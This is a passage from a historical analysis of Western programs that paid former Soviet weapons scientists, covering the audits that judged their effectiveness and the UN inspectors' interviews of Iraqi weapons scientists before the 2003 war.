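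The auditors had to give 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit, and they could not ask for records of a scientist's other work. The agreements also did not require anyone to give up weapons research, so a Russian physicist could spend part of the year on an ISTC project and the rest on nuclear weapons for his own government. This was consistent with the program's main aim of keeping knowledge from spreading to other countries.

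By 1998 the average project cost about $320,000 and lasted 30 months. The ISTC's totals at the time were 593 projects and 21,000 participants, or about 35 people per project. The work varied widely. ISTC's *Annual Report* (2001) describes 36 scientists and technicians in Belarus building a portable laser to clean works of art, and a $250,000 project that won a Russian state prize for work at the Sarov weapons laboratory on semiconductors in very strong magnetic fields.

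### Four programs and three theories

Ukraine did not want to join a center based in Moscow, so in 1993 it signed a separate agreement with the United States, Canada and Sweden. The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU) began funding projects in 1995 under nearly the same rules as the ISTC. It was much smaller and depended more on the United States, which supplied 72 percent of its project money, compared with 45 percent at the ISTC.

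Both centers mainly gave scientists an income until the economy recovered. The Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), which began in 1994, was meant to lead to private-sector jobs. American national laboratories worked with former Soviet weapons institutes on technologies that a company might eventually want to sell. The laboratories also received much of the budget. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) found that 63 percent of the $63.5 million spent by June 1998 had stayed in the United States and 37 percent had gone to the institutes. It was unknown how much of the institutes' share reached individual scientists.

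The ISTC also tried to attract companies. From 1997 it let outside "partners" pay for research through the center and share its tax exemptions. In 2001 partners supplied $30.8 million of its $75.8 million in new project money, and they included US government agencies as well as firms such as Bayer and 3M. According to GAO, private companies had provided $9.3 million, or less than 3 percent, of the $328.5 million that the two centers had received for projects by March 2001.

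The Nuclear Cities Initiative (NCI), which the United States and Russia agreed on in September 1998, aimed to create lasting civilian jobs in the closed cities and help Russia shrink its weapons complex. It started in three cities, Sarov, Snezhinsk and Zheleznogorsk. It paid for things such as business training, small business loans and converted buildings, but did not pay scientists directly.

| Program | How it was supposed to work | Money | Reach |
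|---|---|---|---|
| ISTC | Short-term income from research grants | $283.2 million for projects, 1994 to March 2001 | More than 41,000 researchers by the end of 2001, in Russia and five other countries |
| STCU | The same | $45.3 million for projects, 1995 to March 2001 | Ukraine, Georgia and Uzbekistan |
| IPP | Business partners who would take over from the government | About $110 million committed by December 2000 | Institutes in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan |
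| NCI | New civilian jobs in closed cities | $15.9 million spent by December 2000 | About 370 people in three cities |

The NCI's largest employer was the Open Computing Center in Sarov, a civilian center that opened in 1999. A Western manufacturer had sold Russia 16 high-speed computers in violation of US export law, and they had ended up at the weapons design institute. The Russian Ministry of Atomic Energy agreed to move them out in return for American support for the center. By the end of 2000, the NCI had spent about $1.2 million on the center, including computers, site preparation and staff contracts. The center accounted for about 40 percent of the work that the NCI had created. If that means 40 percent of the 370 people, the center employed roughly 150, and the NCI spent about $8,000 per person over at most two years.

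The staff wrote software and built computer models for the oil and gas industry, among other things, mostly under research contracts from Los Alamos. They worked part-time, and the center's director said they still did weapons work at the design institute and drew a salary there. A Los Alamos official said the laboratory had not benefited directly from their research, but that the research had made the staff more attractive to Western companies.

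Some evidence supported that. The NCI set aside $40,000, part of it for a US laboratory's expenses, for a trial in which four of the scientists worked on test problems for an American engineering software company. The company trained them in the United States and signed a commercial contract in March 2001. An international bank was also trying out the center's programmers. The director hoped the center could support itself within seven years, and the Energy Department thought it might employ more than 500 people by 2005.

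Even that would have been a small part of the 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs that Russia said it needed in the closed cities. The NCI's 370 mostly part-time jobs came to about 1 percent of this. In 1999 Energy Department officials thought the program might receive $600 million over five years, but Congress gave it far less. About 70 percent of what the program spent by the end of 2000 stayed in the United States, chiefly to cover the national laboratories' overhead and labor, and Russian officials complained about this. Around half of the projects were not designed to create jobs for weapons scientists and paid for things like medical equipment and school exchanges. The Energy Department argued that better living conditions would attract investors, but none of the industry officials GAO interviewed agreed.

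### Biological weapons scientists

The ISTC concentrated on nuclear scientists at first. In 1995, 63 percent of the experts on its projects had a background in nuclear weapons, 4 percent in biological weapons and 3 percent in chemical weapons. The National Research Council recommended bringing in more biological and chemical institutes. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000) reported that the former Soviet biological weapons institutes had up to 15,000 underpaid scientists and researchers.

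The United States had begun working with these institutes in the mid-1990s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*, several US agencies sponsored joint research between American scientists and former Soviet biological weapons scientists, mostly through the science centers. By 2001 biotechnology was the ISTC's largest field, receiving $29.6 million of that year's $75.8 million in new project money.

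Biological projects were harder to screen than most others because defensive and offensive research on dangerous microbes can look much the same. Reviewers also worried that grants might keep open a weapons institute that would otherwise have cut back its research for lack of money.

The Vector institute in Siberia held one of the two stocks of smallpox virus that the World Health Organization had approved for research. American agencies spent more than $4 million there through the ISTC on safer laboratories and on research into vaccines and antiviral drugs, and work with the live virus began in April 2001. The money made a dangerous collection safer and gave Vector's specialists respectable jobs, but it also kept them in practice. Schweitzer expected former weapons scientists to become less of a risk as their skills grew rusty, and that is less likely if their civilian work uses the same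 skills.

### What it cost per scientist

In 2001 the ISTC paid $29.9 million in grants to 22,704 people, or about $1,315 each. Most of them worked on ISTC projects for only a small part of the year, and the average was 58 days. Together they worked 1,323,691 days, equivalent to 6,020 people working full-time by the ISTC's standard of 220 days a year. Pay for a full year's work was therefore about $4,960, close to Schweitzer's estimate of $5,000.

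GAO's figures for 2000 show how few of the senior weapons scientists on projects funded by the State Department worked anything like full-time:

| Days worked in 2000 | Senior scientists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 3,156 | 48% |
| 51 to 100 | 1,773 | 27% |
| 101 to 150 | 961 | 15% |
| 151 to 200 | 447 | 7% |
| More than 200 | 207 | 3% |

Adding up several years gives a higher cost per person. By mid-1998 the ISTC had approved nearly $175 million for projects with 21,000 participants, or about $8,300 each. The money covered equipment, travel and overhead as well as pay, and some of it was for work not yet done. The participants included junior scientists and technicians, who were less of a concern to the donors. The total leaves out the cost of running the center, and the office space and support staff that Russia provided.

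The average grant, $1,315, equaled about 330 days' pay at the Russian average of $4 a day. But the grants could not match what a determined foreign buyer might pay. In 1998 American journalists heard that Iran was offering Russian biologists $5,000 a month, about what the ISTC paid for a full year of work. Alessi and Lehman thought most scientists preferred to stay at home, in which case a grant only had to make staying bearable.

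It is less clear what share of senior weapons scientists the money reached. By 2001 the two centers had employed about 21,000 of them with money from all donors. That was between 28 and 70 percent, depending on the estimate of the total. The State Department thought it was about half, but admitted that its evidence was anecdotal.

The part-time figures also suggest that the ISTC did not keep scientists too busy to work for anyone else. The average participant in 2001 had about 160 working days left after that year's ISTC work, and the donors had no right to check how participants spent those days.

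## Whether the payments worked, and how the programs ended

Few Soviet weapons scientists seem to have gone to work for Iran, Iraq or North Korea after 1991, but most would probably have stayed without a grant, and nobody knows how many would have left. Supporters of the grants have nevertheless treated the low number as evidence of success. The Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2008) said the Energy Department's program had apparently prevented a brain drain, because so little of the nuclear know-how in hostile countries came directly from Russia. Until 2005, favorable assessments also relied largely on what grant recipients and their institutes told visitors.

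### The review of 1996

The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the ISTC had met its main aim of giving weapons scientists civilian work. By March of that year, ISTC grants had paid part of the salaries of about 12,500 scientists and engineers. At the Sarov weapons laboratory, then known as Arzamas-16, about 50 projects took up roughly half the working time of 1,200 people. ISTC money made up 10 to 50 percent of the budget at some institutes, but less than 2 percent at the Kurchatov Institute, a large nuclear research center in Moscow.

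A National Research Council committee visited 13 institutes, all of which took part in ISTC projects, and met about 100 scientists. It reported that these scientists were now earning enough to survive where they were, and so were less likely to emigrate, "except, perhaps, to Europe or the United States". The committee therefore heard mostly from people who had grants and hoped for more, and it had no similar group without grants to compare them with.

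The visits gave the committee a better basis for judging how well the center ran. The committee thought the research was good, and one scientist told it that the ISTC, unlike many Russian institutions, was not corrupt. The committee found no sign that grants were paying for military work, as American newspapers had suggested in 1995. It was less impressed by the center's efforts to help scientists enter the market economy. Russian industry was too poor to buy new technology, and many institutes were still trying to sell what they already made without asking what customers wanted.

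The National Research Council also cautioned that a year or two of support would not permanently change a career, and that the ISTC could not stop determined espionage. It warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do serious damage without emigrating, and that a scientist could pass on information during a trip abroad or over the internet. It thought the realistic goal was to weaken the incentive to sell knowledge. It also believed that researchers spent half their time on grant work on average, though by 2000 most senior scientists on American-funded projects spent less.

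### The audits of 1999 and 2001

In February 1999, GAO published the first harsh audit of IPP, the Energy Department program that tried to find commercial partners for weapons institutes. It found that IPP had employed weapons scientists on research projects but had not led to lasting commercial jobs. Program officials did not always know how many scientists they were paying or whether they were paying the most important ones. Some recipients were still working on Russian weapons of mass destruction.

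Little of the money reached the scientists. The Acronym Institute's *US Report Criticises Programme to Help Russian Scientists* (1999) reported that 51 percent never left the Energy Department. Taxes, overhead, equipment and travel then took a large part of the 37 percent that reached the former Soviet institutes. The Arms Control Association's *Maintaining the Proliferation Fight In the Former Soviet Union*, a 1999 defense of the program, accepts that scientists in Russia got less than half of the money sent there. If the same was true across the whole program, scientists received less than 19 cents of each dollar.

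Senator Jesse Helms, who had requested the audit, was outraged that American taxpayers were supporting Russians who spent part of their time on poison gas, biological agents and new nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's article argues, however, that a scientist whom the Russian military still wants, but can pay for only half his time, may be exactly the kind who should not be left looking for other work. This is a good argument if the aim is to keep knowledge inside Russia, but not if it is to shrink Russia's own weapons programs, and American officials had never fully settled which they wanted.

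GAO had also warned that nine of the 72 nuclear-related projects it reviewed could have military uses. In one, a Russian institute was testing a Los Alamos coating that protects aircraft from corrosion. The Arms Control Association looked at the six projects GAO described and thought none had given away significant defense information. It pointed out that former bomb designers who take up civilian work are likely to end up in materials science, where almost everything has some military application.

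The Energy Department accepted ten of GAO's eleven recommendations in full. Congress then limited the national laboratories to 35 percent of the program's money. It banned payments to people who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction or their missiles, and to people still working on chemical or biological weapons. As GAO describes the law, it did not ban payments to people still working on nuclear weapons.

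GAO's 2001 audits were milder about the two science centers, whose staff checked that scientists carried out the work but could not show that it had kept anyone from helping Iran. In November 2001, GAO told Congress that the United States had only a limited ability to demonstrate a positive effect. Russia restricted access to its sites, and it was inherently hard to tell how aid changed a scientist's motives. The White House budget office ran into the same problem in 2004. Its *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment* gave the State Department's program 100 percent for purpose and planning but 60 percent for results. A 2005 follow-up plan called for monitoring the program's effect on scientists' attitudes.

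### Asking the scientists

By then, Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber had tried to measure those attitudes with a survey, reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). Ball was an analyst at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, and Gerber was a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin. In a memo for PONARS Eurasia, they wrote that they had seen "no evidence that these programs are effective".

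*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004, describes the survey, which covered more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes across Russia. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success, and 38 percent had never applied. As far as Ball knew, nobody had systematically compared participants in these programs with other scientists before.

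Of the scientists surveyed, 21 percent said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12 percent among those who had received Western grants and 25 percent among those who had not. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to move than those who had only Russian ones. Older scientists, women, and people living in or near Moscow were less willing than others. Having worked on weapons made no difference.

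Most respondents also felt strongly responsible for how others used their research, and put Russia's interests above their own. A majority approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. Sixty-one percent said that Western grants and contracts had encouraged Russian scientists to do more work with non-military uses.

Ball concluded that "the programs work". Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between 12 and 25 percent. With about 300 people in each group, those rates would mean 36 willing scientists among the grant recipients and 75 among the others, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 7 to 19 percentage points. The interval would be somewhat wider if colleagues at the same institute tended to think alike. (The two rates imply an overall figure of 18.5 percent rather than 21, so Ball and Gerber may have adjusted them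 for other differences between the groups.)

The two groups may also have differed before anyone received a grant, which is harder to rule out. Scientists who won Western money had probably done better research on average, and had more foreign contacts and better prospects at home or in the West, so they would have had less reason to consider North Korea anyway. The comparison with holders of Russian grants partly controls for this, because they too had persuaded someone to fund their work, but they may still have had fewer Western contacts. Selection could also have biased the results in the other direction, since the State Department gave some preference to institutes it considered especially risky.

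Unsuccessful applicants would make a better comparison group, since they had also wanted Western money. But they made up only 12 percent of the sample, or about 72 people. If a quarter of them were willing to go, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. The figures from Ball's lecture combine the unsuccessful applicants with the much larger group who had never applied.

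The survey also missed the people who worried Western governments most, those working at the nuclear weapons laboratories, because the Ministry of Atomic Energy did not let Ball and Gerber into its institutes. They instead chose institutes elsewhere whose research could be relevant to weapons. Former weapons researchers at those institutes answered much like their colleagues, which is somewhat reassuring, but designers in a closed city had different pay, different restrictions and probably different offers. The grant question covered Western grants in general, so the result does not measure the effect of the ISTC alone.

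Being willing to consider a job is also very different from taking one. If 21 percent of Schweitzer's 60,000 specialists had been willing, there would have been about 12,600 potential recruits, far more than the number known to have gone. Most of them never received an offer, could not leave, or would have decided against it. On the other hand, someone already negotiating with Iran would have been unlikely to tell an interviewer.

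Recipients also had a reason to give the answer their donors wanted. The State Department's science centers program paid for the survey, and Livermore, where Ball worked, helped run IPP projects. If the most willing scientists declined to answer, 21 percent is too low, and if willing grant recipients were especially likely to decline, the gap between the groups is too wide. Still, this is the best evidence that grants made a difference. They probably account for some of the gap, but the survey cannot show how much.

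### The audit of 2007

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed IPP again in 2007. The Energy Department had spent about $309 million on the program since 1994. The department said it had supported more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians and helped create 2,790 private-sector jobs.

GAO obtained complete payment records for 97 projects with 6,453 participants. To get paid, participants had to fill in a form on which they stated any weapons experience. More than half claimed none:

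| Participants in 97 projects | People | Share of people | Amount paid | Share of money | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed weapons experience | 2,981 | 46% | $15.0 million | 60% | about $5,000 |
| Claimed no weapons experience | 3,472 | 54% | $10.1 million | 40% | about $2,900 |

Under the department's rules, at least 60 percent of the people on each project were supposed to have Soviet-era weapons experience, but 58 of the 97 projects fell short. In a $1 million project to develop a particle accelerator, 66 of the 75 people paid claimed no such experience. Across the projects, 972 participants were born in 1970 or later, so they were at most 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed.

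Up to ten stages of review should have prevented this, but each reviewer tended to rely on another. Staff at five national laboratories said they had neither the time nor the means to check backgrounds and thought this was the department's job. Department officials usually checked only the leading scientists. The organizations that made the payments relied largely on what the institutes told them.

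The people on a project could also change after its approval. The department reviewed 18 people for a project on straw-fired boilers in Ukraine, but only five of them were among the 24 who eventually received money. A project to find new biologically active compounds grew from 27 people to 152. In July 2007, the leader of a third project, on microorganisms, told GAO that neither he nor his institute had ever worked on biological weapons. The department canceled the project by the end of the month.

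The job figures were unreliable too. Nobody audited them, and 898 of the 2,790 jobs were part-time. The department credited one project, on thorium fuel for reactors, with 510 jobs. More than 400 of these had depended on a separate contract from the department, and by the time of the audit no more than 12 people still worked on anything related to the project. Another institute had supposedly gained 350 jobs from several projects, but its officials could account for no more than 160, most of them part-time.

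The Energy Department objected to most of this. It said the financial records of all its projects showed that most participants had weapons experience and had received most of the money. It gave little weight to what institute staff said when asked about their past, and laboratory officials said some participants were under instructions not to discuss it. The department also accused GAO of leaving out inconvenient facts. GAO had described a Ukrainian institute's $500,000 renovation, with a marble foyer, as a sign that institutes no longer needed help, but the department said a former employee who had done well in the West had donated the money.

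GAO replied that it had used payment records as well as interviews, and doubted that the department could have analyzed every project in the short time it had to comment. GAO also had a good answer to the secrecy objection in at least one case. Auditors had found that 90 percent of the people on a project to detect biological contamination had no weapons background, and the laboratory in charge said that participants were not allowed to discuss such a background. But the payment records showed that nothing had prevented the project's scientists from declaring one.

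The two sides' totals could both be right. The 97 projects were not a random sample, and they covered 38 percent of everyone the program had supported. A majority of all 16,770 people would have had weapons experience if just over 52 percent of those outside the 97 projects had it. A bare majority would still have been a poor result for a program that Congress had told not to pay anyone without such experience.

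The department and GAO also disagreed about paying young scientists. The department argued that projects sometimes needed young scientists in order to succeed commercially. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes GAO visited said the money helped them hire and keep younger staff, and GAO thought this might prolong the risk the program was supposed to reduce. Livermore officials told GAO that age should not exclude anyone, because weapons expertise can pass from one generation to the next. But if older designers do pass on tacit knowledge at work, paying a weapons institute to recruit could help preserve that knowledge.

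### Whose interests the programs served

Sharon Weiner's explanation is that the agencies running the programs shaped them to suit their own interests. Her book *Our Own Worst Enemy* (2011) follows four American programs from their design onward and assesses their successes and failures.

GAO's findings on IPP fit this argument well. The national laboratories proposed the projects, reviewed the proposals through a board of their representatives, and received money to supervise the work. The department measured success by counting people and jobs, which rewarded large projects whether or not they reached anyone dangerous. It derived its target of 17,000 scientists a year from a 1991 estimate that 60,000 former Soviet experts posed a risk. In 2006, it acknowledged that the number had fallen to about 35,000 but did not change the target.

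The department also extended IPP to Iraq and Libya from 2004, and in 2006 it began using the program to support an American plan to expand civilian nuclear power around the world. A senior official told GAO that this was a way to keep the program relevant. By May 2007 the department had spent about $934,000 on its work in Libya, of which $910,000 stayed at American laboratories. It defended the split by saying that Libya was paying its own scientists, which was true but also meant that they did not have the problem IPP was created to solve.

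The State Department, by contrast, drew up criteria for "graduating" institutes that could pay their staff regularly and attract other funding. It considered the Kurchatov Institute to have graduated in 2003, but the Energy Department then started six more projects there and at a related company. The Energy Department was supporting 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department thought no longer needed help. The State Department may have found it easier to end funding because it had no laboratories of its own to support.

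A program can serve institutional interests and still be useful. The laboratories had their own contacts in the Soviet weapons complex and could start work quickly, and IPP funded over 200 projects in its first year. The money may have done some good where it was spent inefficiently. The Arms Control Association quotes officials at three institutes who said IPP had kept their laboratory or institute from closing. Weiner's argument is more useful for explaining why the programs spread their money so widely and took so long to end than for judging whether they changed what any scientist did.

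### Known attempts and leaks

The best-known attempt to leave came before the ISTC had made any grants. In late 1992, Russian security services stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they were about to fly to North Korea. The specialists came from the Makeyev design bureau in the Urals, which had designed most of the Soviet navy's submarine-launched ballistic missiles. The fears of 1992 had a real basis, since a poor and isolated state had been able to recruit a large group of experienced people from a major design bureau.

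Vyacheslav Danilenko, an explosives specialist who had spent much of his career at Chelyabinsk-70, worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, officially to help produce tiny industrial diamonds. In November 2011, the IAEA reported strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran with explosives work relevant to nuclear weapons. It did not name the expert, but journalists and outside analysts identified him as Danilenko. He denied having worked on nuclear weapons, and his diamond research was genuine.

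If the IAEA was right, Danilenko's case is the most important known failure of the effort to contain Soviet expertise. He was in Iran when the grant programs were near their largest, in the years just before Iran halted its weapons program. His case also fits Schweitzer's view that states wanted narrow specialists more than scientific leaders. He had left the weapons laboratory by the early 1990s, so grants that went to teams at existing institutes could easily miss him. Because his work had a legitimate civilian purpose, he did not need to defect or hide.

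Some expertise reached Iran with the Russian government's approval. Russia was building a nuclear power plant for Iran at Bushehr, and some of the institutes that received IPP money also worked on the plant. Arnaudo's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* reports that some members of Congress asked whether the United States was indirectly supporting Iran's nuclear program. Work on a power plant can teach skills related to weapons work, though the plant itself is not a weapons program. Grants can make scientists less desperate, but they don't affect contracts signed by the scientists' own government.

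These cases are too few to show how much knowledge leaked, and they are only the ones that somebody discovered. An airport guard can notice dozens of engineers with tickets to Pyongyang, but someone who consults on short visits or answers questions by email is much harder to detect. The small number of known emigrants is therefore good evidence that the mass exodus never happened, but much weaker evidence that little knowledge leaked.

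### Why most scientists stayed

Many scientists did leave their institutes, but mostly not for countries like Iraq. Graham (2002) writes that many leading scientists took top positions in the United States and Europe. Others left science altogether. Directors of some of the institutes that GAO visited in 2001 said about half of their staff had left within two years of the Soviet collapse, mainly junior scientists, technicians and support staff. Someone who could find a job at a Western university or a Moscow bank had little reason to consider Iraq. Some of this brain drain may have helped the West, since it took people with useful skills off the market at no cost to the donors.

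Those who remained had family and friends in Russia, and many cared about their country. Ball and Gerber's respondents expressed a strong sense of national duty, although people may exaggerate this in a survey. Older scientists were less willing to leave, which fits this explanation, since they were likely to have more ties at home. The state could also keep people from leaving. Russian law let it deny foreign travel for years to anyone who had known state secrets, and the closed cities were easier to watch than Moscow.

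Russia's economic recovery removed much of the pressure on scientists after about 2000. The economy grew by an average of about 6 percent a year from 1998 to 2006. By 2007, officials at 14 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO visited said their institutes paid salaries regularly, funding had increased, and there was little danger of scientists moving to countries of concern. Many worried more about losing scientists to the United States and Western Europe, and they valued IPP money because it helped prevent that.

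The importance of these explanations changed over time. The grants mostly came too late to explain why scientists stayed in 1992 and 1993. After about 2002, the recovery alone probably explains why scientists at most Russian institutes stayed. The case for the grants is strongest for the years in between, especially around Russia's 1998 financial crisis. That November, 3,000 workers at Chelyabinsk-70 protested over unpaid wages, and the number of senior scientists on American-funded ISTC projects peaked a year later. Many of the officials GAO interviewed in 2007 also said the help had mattered most in the late 1990s.

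Western governments could think the grants worth paying for without being sure they worked, because the programs cost little compared with the harm that even one well-placed weapons designer could do. But the same reasoning could justify paying almost any number of scientists forever. It also depends on reaching the right people, and Danilenko's case and the 2007 audit suggest that the programs often did not.

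### Russia leaves

The Nuclear Cities Initiative was the first of the four programs to end. Its agreement with Russia expired, the two governments did not renew it, and the program closed in September 2006. That month, the deputy head of Russia's Atomic Energy Agency said the country no longer needed American assistance and found it easier to pay for its own nuclear security projects. In July 2007, another senior official at the agency told GAO that Russian scientists no longer posed a proliferation risk.

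Russia had never been entirely comfortable with the arrangement. The parliament had worried about spying in 1993, and critics had told the National Research Council's committee in 1996 that foreigners were stealing Russia's best ideas and brightest scientists. By the mid-2000s, the Russian and Ukrainian governments were increasingly resisting the rule that scientists declare their weapons experience. Russia had a strong reason to put up with such intrusions while its institutes were desperate for money, but that reason disappeared once its budget recovered.

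In August 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the ISTC. It took effect in 2015, after existing projects had wound down. The center moved its headquarters from Moscow to Astana, Kazakhstan, and in December 2015 the remaining members signed a new agreement to keep it going. With Russia's withdrawal, the donors lost their main channel to the scientists for whom they had created the center. Russia's weapons laboratories were much better funded by then, but Western governments could no longer send staff to interview scientists there and inspect their projects.

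The ISTC still exists, but paying underemployed weapons scientists is now a small part of what it does. It runs training and research projects on nuclear, chemical and biological safety and security, including some in Africa and the Middle East. The European Union has paid for much of this work. The center's other members in 2025 included the United States, Japan, South Korea and Norway, along with Kazakhstan and several other former Soviet states.

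The center in Ukraine stayed in Kyiv. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, it again had to support scientists whose institutes were short of money, this time because of war. The United States and the European Union were its main funders. In January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organizations, including the Ukrainian center but not the ISTC.

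## Questioning, detaining and employing Iraqi weapons scientists after 1991

Russia could stop Western donors from sending staff into its weapons laboratories, but Iraq had much less choice about admitting inspectors because it had just lost a war. In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons program and all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers. The Council left the nuclear program to the IAEA and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the rest. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced UNSCOM in 1999. Its *Summary of the compendium of Iraq’s proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) describes an exchange of letters in May 1991 that let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq without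 notice, copy any record and interview people.

### People as evidence

In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons and the related records, so inspectors could never account for everything by counting it. They had to rely on suppliers' information, surviving papers and the people who had done the work to determine what Iraq had made.

Inspectors took years to identify the people who had worked in Iraq's weapons programs. Iraq named about 200 members of its chemical weapons program. According to UNMOVIC's *Interlinks between Iraq’s Weapons Programmes*, inspectors identified another 1,400 from documents, including a telephone directory of the main chemical weapons plant, Muthanna, and records of Baath party meetings. They estimated that 1,500 to 2,000 people had worked directly in the program, including about 60 with doctorates, 200 engineers and 600 technicians. The biological program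 had about 100 people, of whom perhaps 25 were key.

The nerve agent VX is the best example of what interviews added to site visits. In 1991 Iraq declared that it had only done laboratory research on VX. UNSCOM learned from procurement data and former suppliers that Iraq had bought large quantities of the chemicals needed to make it. Interviews with Iraqi scientists and technicians then helped identify gaps in the official account, and defectors described work on putting VX into weapons. In 1996 Iraq admitted that it had produced 3.9 metric tons, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005). Inspectors had been visiting Iraqi chemical sites since 1991, but without the other evidence they had not known where to take samples. They found chemical traces of VX on production equipment only in 1997, after they had established which plant had made it.

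The most important informant was Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the Military Industrialization Commission, which ran Iraq's arms industry. He fled to Jordan in August 1995. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official review of the Iraq war, Iraq then admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "deliberately misleading" and released extensive information on its chemical, biological and missile programs. Much of the benefit of the defection therefore came from the Iraqi government's fear of what he might say. Kamel told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons on his orders. This was largely true, but it influenced Western governments less than the new proof that Iraq had been lying. In February 1996 he accepted an offer of pardon and returned to Iraq, where gunmen killed him within days.

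Interviews also had technical weaknesses. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* reports that inspectors often asked vague questions, hoping for a revealing answer, and that some recordings were impossible to understand. Inspectors who compared notes afterwards found they had interpreted the same answers very differently, and a second translator often read a document differently from the first. Inspectors also had to phrase questions carefully, because an Iraqi who made a mistake or embarrassed the regime could be in danger.

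### The interview clause of Resolution 1441

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. Their new powers came from the UN Security Council's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441*, which obliged Iraq to give them private access to anyone they wanted to interview. The inspectors could choose the place, inside or outside Iraq, and could help the person's family to leave as well. They could also exclude Iraqi officials. (A draft of the resolution would have excluded officials from every interview.)

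These powers were meant to protect scientists from intimidation. The Iraq Inquiry records that Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, said that month that most of the interviews in the 1990s had gone well, but that Iraqi representatives had clearly intimidated quite a number of the people questioned. Taking a scientist abroad with his family would put them all out of Saddam's reach. But Blix saw practical problems, and said in December that UNMOVIC would not abduct anyone or act as a defection agency. A scientist had to agree to go, and agreeing was itself dangerous. He would also almost certainly leave some relatives in Iraq.

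UNMOVIC struggled at first to interview Iraqis in private. On January 27, 2003, Blix told the Security Council that it had asked to see 11 people in Baghdad, and that all of them had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at the offices of the Iraqi directorate that dealt with inspectors. He also complained, according to the UN (2003) summary of the meeting, that Iraq had supplied about 400 names for its chemical, biological and missile programs and later added 80, while UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500. By the next day UNMOVIC had made 16 requests and still had not held a private interview, according to a statement on the website of the IAEA (2003). Reuters reported that UNMOVIC held its first three, without tape recorders, on February 6 and 7.

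UNMOVIC had requested 54 private interviews and held 14 by the time the inspectors left on March 18, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Blix complained in a report quoted by UN News (2003) at the beginning of March that only people nominated by Iraq would talk without a tape recorder or a witness, which made these interviews less useful than their number suggests. The IAEA did somewhat better. It had a list of 430 key nuclear staff and interviewed 17 people of its own choosing, two of them in private and without a recording. It thought that most of the interviews had significantly improved its understanding. According to the Iraq Inquiry, it had also settled the terms for interviews abroad, but the war began before anyone went.

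It is not certain who was behind the refusals. Iraq's chief liaison officer with the inspectors, General Husam Muhammad Amin, said his government had done its best to push the scientists to agree, according to the news digest Daily Alert. US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council in February that Saddam had threatened that anyone who accepted an interview abroad would be treated as a spy. This claim is plausible, although much else in Powell's speech was wrong. Blix suggested that some scientists wanted a witness so that they could prove they had said nothing forbidden. Even without a direct order, a scientist could see the risk, because the inspectors would eventually go home and he expected to go on living under Saddam.

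### True denials that looked like lies

Dawn reported in January 2003 that Washington was accusing Iraq of blocking private interviews with its scientists, and the inspectors also took the scientists' refusals as a sign of noncooperation. The refusals showed that Iraqi scientists were frightened, but they were weak evidence that Iraq still had weapons. For example, if a scientist had a 90 percent chance of refusing when Iraq was hiding weapons and an 80 percent chance when it was not, one refusal would raise the probability of hidden weapons from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

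Iraq's record made its denials hard to believe. It had lied about all its programs until 1995, and because it had destroyed weapons without witnesses, it could not prove that they were gone. In January 2003, inspectors found 3,000 pages of documents in a scientist's home, many of them about enriching uranium with lasers. Iraq said that researchers sometimes took work home, but Blix suspected an attempt to hide papers.

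Yet the denials were mostly true. UNMOVIC concluded in 2007 that much of what Iraq had declared after 1995 was accurate. The declaration on anthrax was an exception. Iraq said it had destroyed about 8,500 liters in 1991 but could not prove it. In 2004, in American custody or under American occupation, Iraqi scientists admitted that they had got rid of bulk biological agent at an undeclared site close to one of Saddam's palaces. They had apparently lied about the location because they were afraid of what he would do if he found out. The lie helped to discredit their true claim that the agent had been destroyed.

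UNMOVIC might have cleared this up with more time. Toward the end, Iraq gave it 31 lists of scientists, five of which named people who had handled or destroyed banned material, including anthrax. The inspectors had to leave before they could interview the people who had destroyed the anthrax. It is far from certain that they would have told the truth while Saddam was in power, and UNMOVIC itself said that proving a negative was in many cases impossible. In June 2003, with no weapons found, UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reported Blix's warning that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that unaccounted-for items existed.

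The nuclear inspectors came closer to the truth before the war. IAEA staff inspected rocket factories, checked purchasing records and interviewed Iraqis about aluminum tubes that American officials believed were for enriching uranium. In January 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the tubes seemed to be for rockets, as Iraq claimed, and that he had found no sign of a revived nuclear program. Testimony was most useful when inspectors could compare it with equipment and contracts, but even then it did not persuade the governments that had already decided Iraq was lying.

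### Searches and detentions after the invasion

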